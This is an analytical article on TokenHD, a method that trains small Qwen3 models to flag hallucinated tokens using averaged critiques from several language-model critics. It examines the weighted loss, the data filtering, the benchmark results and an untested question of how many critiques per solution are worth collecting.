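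A system can raise its correlation by copying people's mistakes. In the museum example, the fifth critique marks exactly the hallucinated words and has a correlation of 0.88. The first critique also marks "opened in", although those words are correct, and has a higher correlation of 0.95 because three of the ten people made the same mistake.

A correlation well below 1 is also normal for people. Huang and colleagues marked the English validation answers themselves and compared their marks with the official labels. They averaged 0.43 for IoU and 0.40 for correlation, and the best of them reached 0.48 on both. Their best system scored 0.57 and 0.55, which they describe as better-than-human accuracy, but their annotators didn't have the original references and may have followed different guidelines.

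### Training on soft scores

Training provides a more practical test, because it shows whether a model can learn to find errors from the scores. In TokenHD, Min and colleagues train small Qwen3 models to predict the combined soft score of every token. If that score is *ā<sub>i</sub>* for token *i* and the detector's output is *ŝ<sub>i</sub>*, the standard cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell(\hat{s}_i, \bar{a}_i) = -\bar{a}_i \log \hat{s}_i - (1-\bar{a}_i)\log(1-\hat{s}_i)$$

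Training adjusts the detector to reduce this loss. For a soft score of 0.4, the loss is 0.67 if the detector outputs 0.4, 0.98 if it outputs 0.1 and 1.42 if it outputs 0.9. The loss is always lowest when *ŝ<sub>i</sub>* = *ā<sub>i</sub>*, so the detector learns to reproduce the critics' flag rates, including their biases.

The loss also has a property that bears on how many critiques are worth buying. It is linear in the label, so for one critic

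$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ell\left(\hat{s}_i, a_i^{(c)}\right) = \ell(\hat{s}_i, \bar{a}_i)$$

Training on the average of *C* critiques is the same as training on each critique separately and averaging the losses. Even with one critique per solution, a detector that sees the same kind of mistake in many solutions will learn roughly how often the critic flags it, so training already removes some of the noise that repeated critiques would.

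Most tokens are correct, so a detector can get a low loss by giving everything a low score. Min and colleagues counter this by weighting the two parts of the loss. If a share *h* of a solution's tokens have soft scores above some threshold, the new loss is

$$-(1-h)\,\bar{a}_i\log\hat{s}_i \;-\; h\,(1-\bar{a}_i)\log(1-\hat{s}_i)$$

With *h* at 5%, the part that rewards high scores gets a weight of 0.95 and the part that rewards low scores gets 0.05. This moves the minimum to

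$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{(1-h)\,\bar{a}_i}{(1-h)\,\bar{a}_i + h\,(1-\bar{a}_i)}$$

| Soft score | Best output, standard loss | Best output, weighted loss with *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The best output is above 0.5 whenever the soft score exceeds *h*. A detector that fitted this loss perfectly would flag a token that the critics had flagged only 6% of the time. Real detectors can't fit it perfectly, because *h* is unknown for a new solution. The weighting still pushes them towards flagging more, so their outputs no longer estimate the flag rate.

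Taken literally, the formula also means that the detector learns nothing from clean solutions. If every soft score is 0, then *h* is 0 and the loss is 0 whatever the detector outputs. But Min and colleagues added a small set of clean solutions to balance the data, so their program may calculate the weights differently.

The weighted loss gave a higher F1 on all four mathematics benchmarks when both detectors were set to leave about 96% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. The gain therefore can't be explained by a lower threshold alone.

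### What the filter removes

Min and colleagues dropped incomplete solutions, solutions with a wrong final answer but no flagged tokens, and solutions whose highest combined score was below 0.5. This left about 49,000 solutions.

Under the last rule, no token can reach 0.5 unless o4-mini flags it. A flawed solution therefore fails the filter if o4-mini never flags anything in it, even if the other three critics all quote the same error every time. If o4-mini misses an error, the detector can learn about it only when o4-mini finds another error in the same solution.

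As with a majority vote, using more critiques makes the filter more consistent but also more likely to remove a solution whose only error the critics usually miss.

Dong and colleagues applied an even stricter filter to a test set of mathematics solutions. They kept a solution only if every new judgment agreed with its original labels, which removed 386 of 1,000. Their model's F1 of 89.02% on the rest probably overstates how well it would do on the disputed cases.

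### Results of the trained detectors

Training greatly improved even the smallest detector. The next table gives results on Math-500 for four sizes of Qwen3, in billions of parameters. Before training, the models were simply prompted to act as critics.

| Parameters | F1 on flawed solutions, before | F1 on flawed solutions, after | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
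| 0.6 billion | 9.86% | 63.64% | 94.83% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.00% | 64.39% | 98.06% |
| 4 billion | 42.23% | 64.61% | 98.10% |
| 8 billion | 49.45% | 64.55% | 98.71% |

On all four mathematics benchmarks, the detectors beat three of the four critics that labelled their training data, and only o4-mini did better. A student model can outperform noisy teachers because it learns from the average of many judgments, and here the weighted loss also made the detectors flag tokens more readily. As a result, they raise more false flags. The smallest detector flags 5.17% of the tokens in correct solutions, whereas o4-mini flags 0.07%.

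Min and colleagues describe their trained detectors as improving consistently with size. On Math-500, the detectors' F1 scores differ by less than one point, and the main benefit of larger detectors is fewer false flags. The improvement is clearer on OlympiadBench mathematics problems, where F1 rises from 64.99% to 68.45%.

The detectors' performance depends on which model wrote the solutions. The largest detector's F1 was 64.55% on Math-500 solutions from GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the training solutions, but 41.42% on solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini's mathematics solutions and code from both models to the training data raised F1 on Gemini's solutions only to 42.47%. The same mixture raised F1 on GPT-4o-mini's answers to Code-Elo, a programming benchmark, from 49.37% to 73.61%. A lack of similar training examples therefore explains the weak result on code better than the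 weak result on Gemini's mathematics, where the critics may have missed more of the errors.

These F1 scores all depend on reference labels from other language models. Two further experiments use the correct final answer instead. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each problem it had got wrong, and the detector chose one.

| Way of choosing | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 25.8% |
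| Lowest average token score | 31.8% |
| Lowest average over the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest single token score | 35.2% |
| At least one of the ten is correct | 56.4% |

The detector clearly helps, but the best rule uses only the token it scores as least likely to be wrong, which can't show where an error is. The detector may instead give lower scores throughout a solution that looks sound. If so, this result is poor evidence that it can locate errors.

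In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini tried up to three times to correct its wrong solutions. It succeeded in 16.9% of cases without hints, 19.1% with suspect paragraphs marked and 19.9% with the detector's suspect tokens marked. Marking the reference errors raised the rate only to 20.3%, so the experiment could show little benefit from better labels.

### Checks on the labels

Min and colleagues also tested whether the combined labels make better training data than o4-mini's alone, using Qwen3-8B and one set of mathematics problems. Detectors trained on the weighted ensemble's labels did better than those trained on o4-mini's. Min and colleagues conclude that different models detect different errors.

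The ensemble's advantage could also come partly from having more critiques. If every critic produces *C* critiques, four critics produce 4*C* and o4-mini alone produces *C*. Min and colleagues do not mention giving o4-mini extra runs to compensate. However, the weaker critics have small weights, which limits how much noise their critiques can remove.

Human raters checked the reference labels used for testing but not the soft scores used for training. They gave the labels overall ratings of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. For mathematics and science, they gave 4.69 for whether the marked text was really wrong and 4.57 for whether the marks covered the major errors. For code, coverage was rated higher than correctness, at 4.69 compared with 4.40, which Min and colleagues attribute to unclear boundaries within blocks of code.

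These ratings support using the reference labels to compare detectors. They don't show how accurate the averaged critiques were, because nobody rated those.

### The missing test of *C*

Neither the TokenHD paper nor the model card for the released detector, *TokenHD-8B*, gives the value of *C*. Min and colleagues also don't compare labels from one critique with labels from several, or detectors trained on each. Their results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much repeating the critiques helps.

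The ranking comparison also leaves out averaged critiques. The largest detector had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90 on the four mathematics benchmarks, 0.04 to 0.09 above the best critic. But the detector could give any score from 0 to 1, while the critics could give only 0 or 1. Min and colleagues say this reflects a real difference in ability. That is true of a single critique, but averaging produces graded scores without any training. In the museum example, the five critiques have an average AUROC of 0.71, and their soft scores have an AUROC of 0.92.

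How much averaging would help o4-mini depends on whether it misses the same tokens in every run. Suppose it finds about 70% of the hallucinated tokens in each run, as its Math-500 results suggest, and almost never flags correct ones. If it finds the same 70% every time, averaging changes nothing. If each hallucinated token instead has an independent 70% chance of being flagged in each run, five runs would give 99.8% of them a score above zero, and the AUROC would be close to 1. Averaged critiques could therefore rank tokens worse or much better than the trained detector.

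An experiment to settle this could collect 20 independent critiques of each solution from one critic, with the prompt and temperature fixed. Averaging random subsets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 critiques would give soft scores for each value of *C*. People would mark the solutions from scratch, including the correct ones, to provide reference labels. Researchers would need to report F1 both at a threshold of 0.5, which amounts to a majority vote, and at one chosen on separate data, because a majority vote can hide a benefit that the soft scores retain.

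Only two values of *C* are needed for a first estimate of what repetition can achieve. If *E<sub>C</sub>* is the average squared error with *C* critiques, *B* is the squared bias and *V* is the variance of one critique, then *E<sub>C</sub>* = *B* + *V*/*C*. It follows that

$$B = \frac{5E_5 - E_1}{4}$$

If the error is 0.30 with one critique and 0.132 with five, *B* is 0.09, and adding more critiques will not bring the expected error below that. The errors measured at the other values of *C* would test the prediction.

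Dong and colleagues already have suitable data for testing soft scores. They ran their span-marking model ten times on English questions from the PsiloQA dataset and averaged the ten F1 scores, which gave 73.90%. They could instead average the ten sets of labels and calculate F1 once, without running the model again.

A training comparison would need detectors with the same size, solutions and loss weights, so that only *C* changes. Researchers would have to choose the solutions before creating the labels, because the usual filter removes different solutions at different values of *C*. Training one detector on the soft scores and another on their majority votes would show whether graded labels help. Another comparison, between 20 critiques from o4-mini and five from each of four critics, could separate the effect of repeating critiques from the effect of varying the critic.

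With four critics and 49,000 solutions, raising *C* by 1 adds 196,000 critiques, not counting the solutions that the filter removes. The same 40,000 critiques could cover 40,000 solutions once, 8,000 five times or 2,000 twenty times. Min and colleagues found that their detectors improved much more slowly after using about half of the training data, which suggests that random noise in the labels was no longer the main limit at that size. Repeated critiques may therefore help most when solutions are scarce. If there are plenty of solutions, critiquing more of them once each could train a better detector, even though each label would be less reliable.
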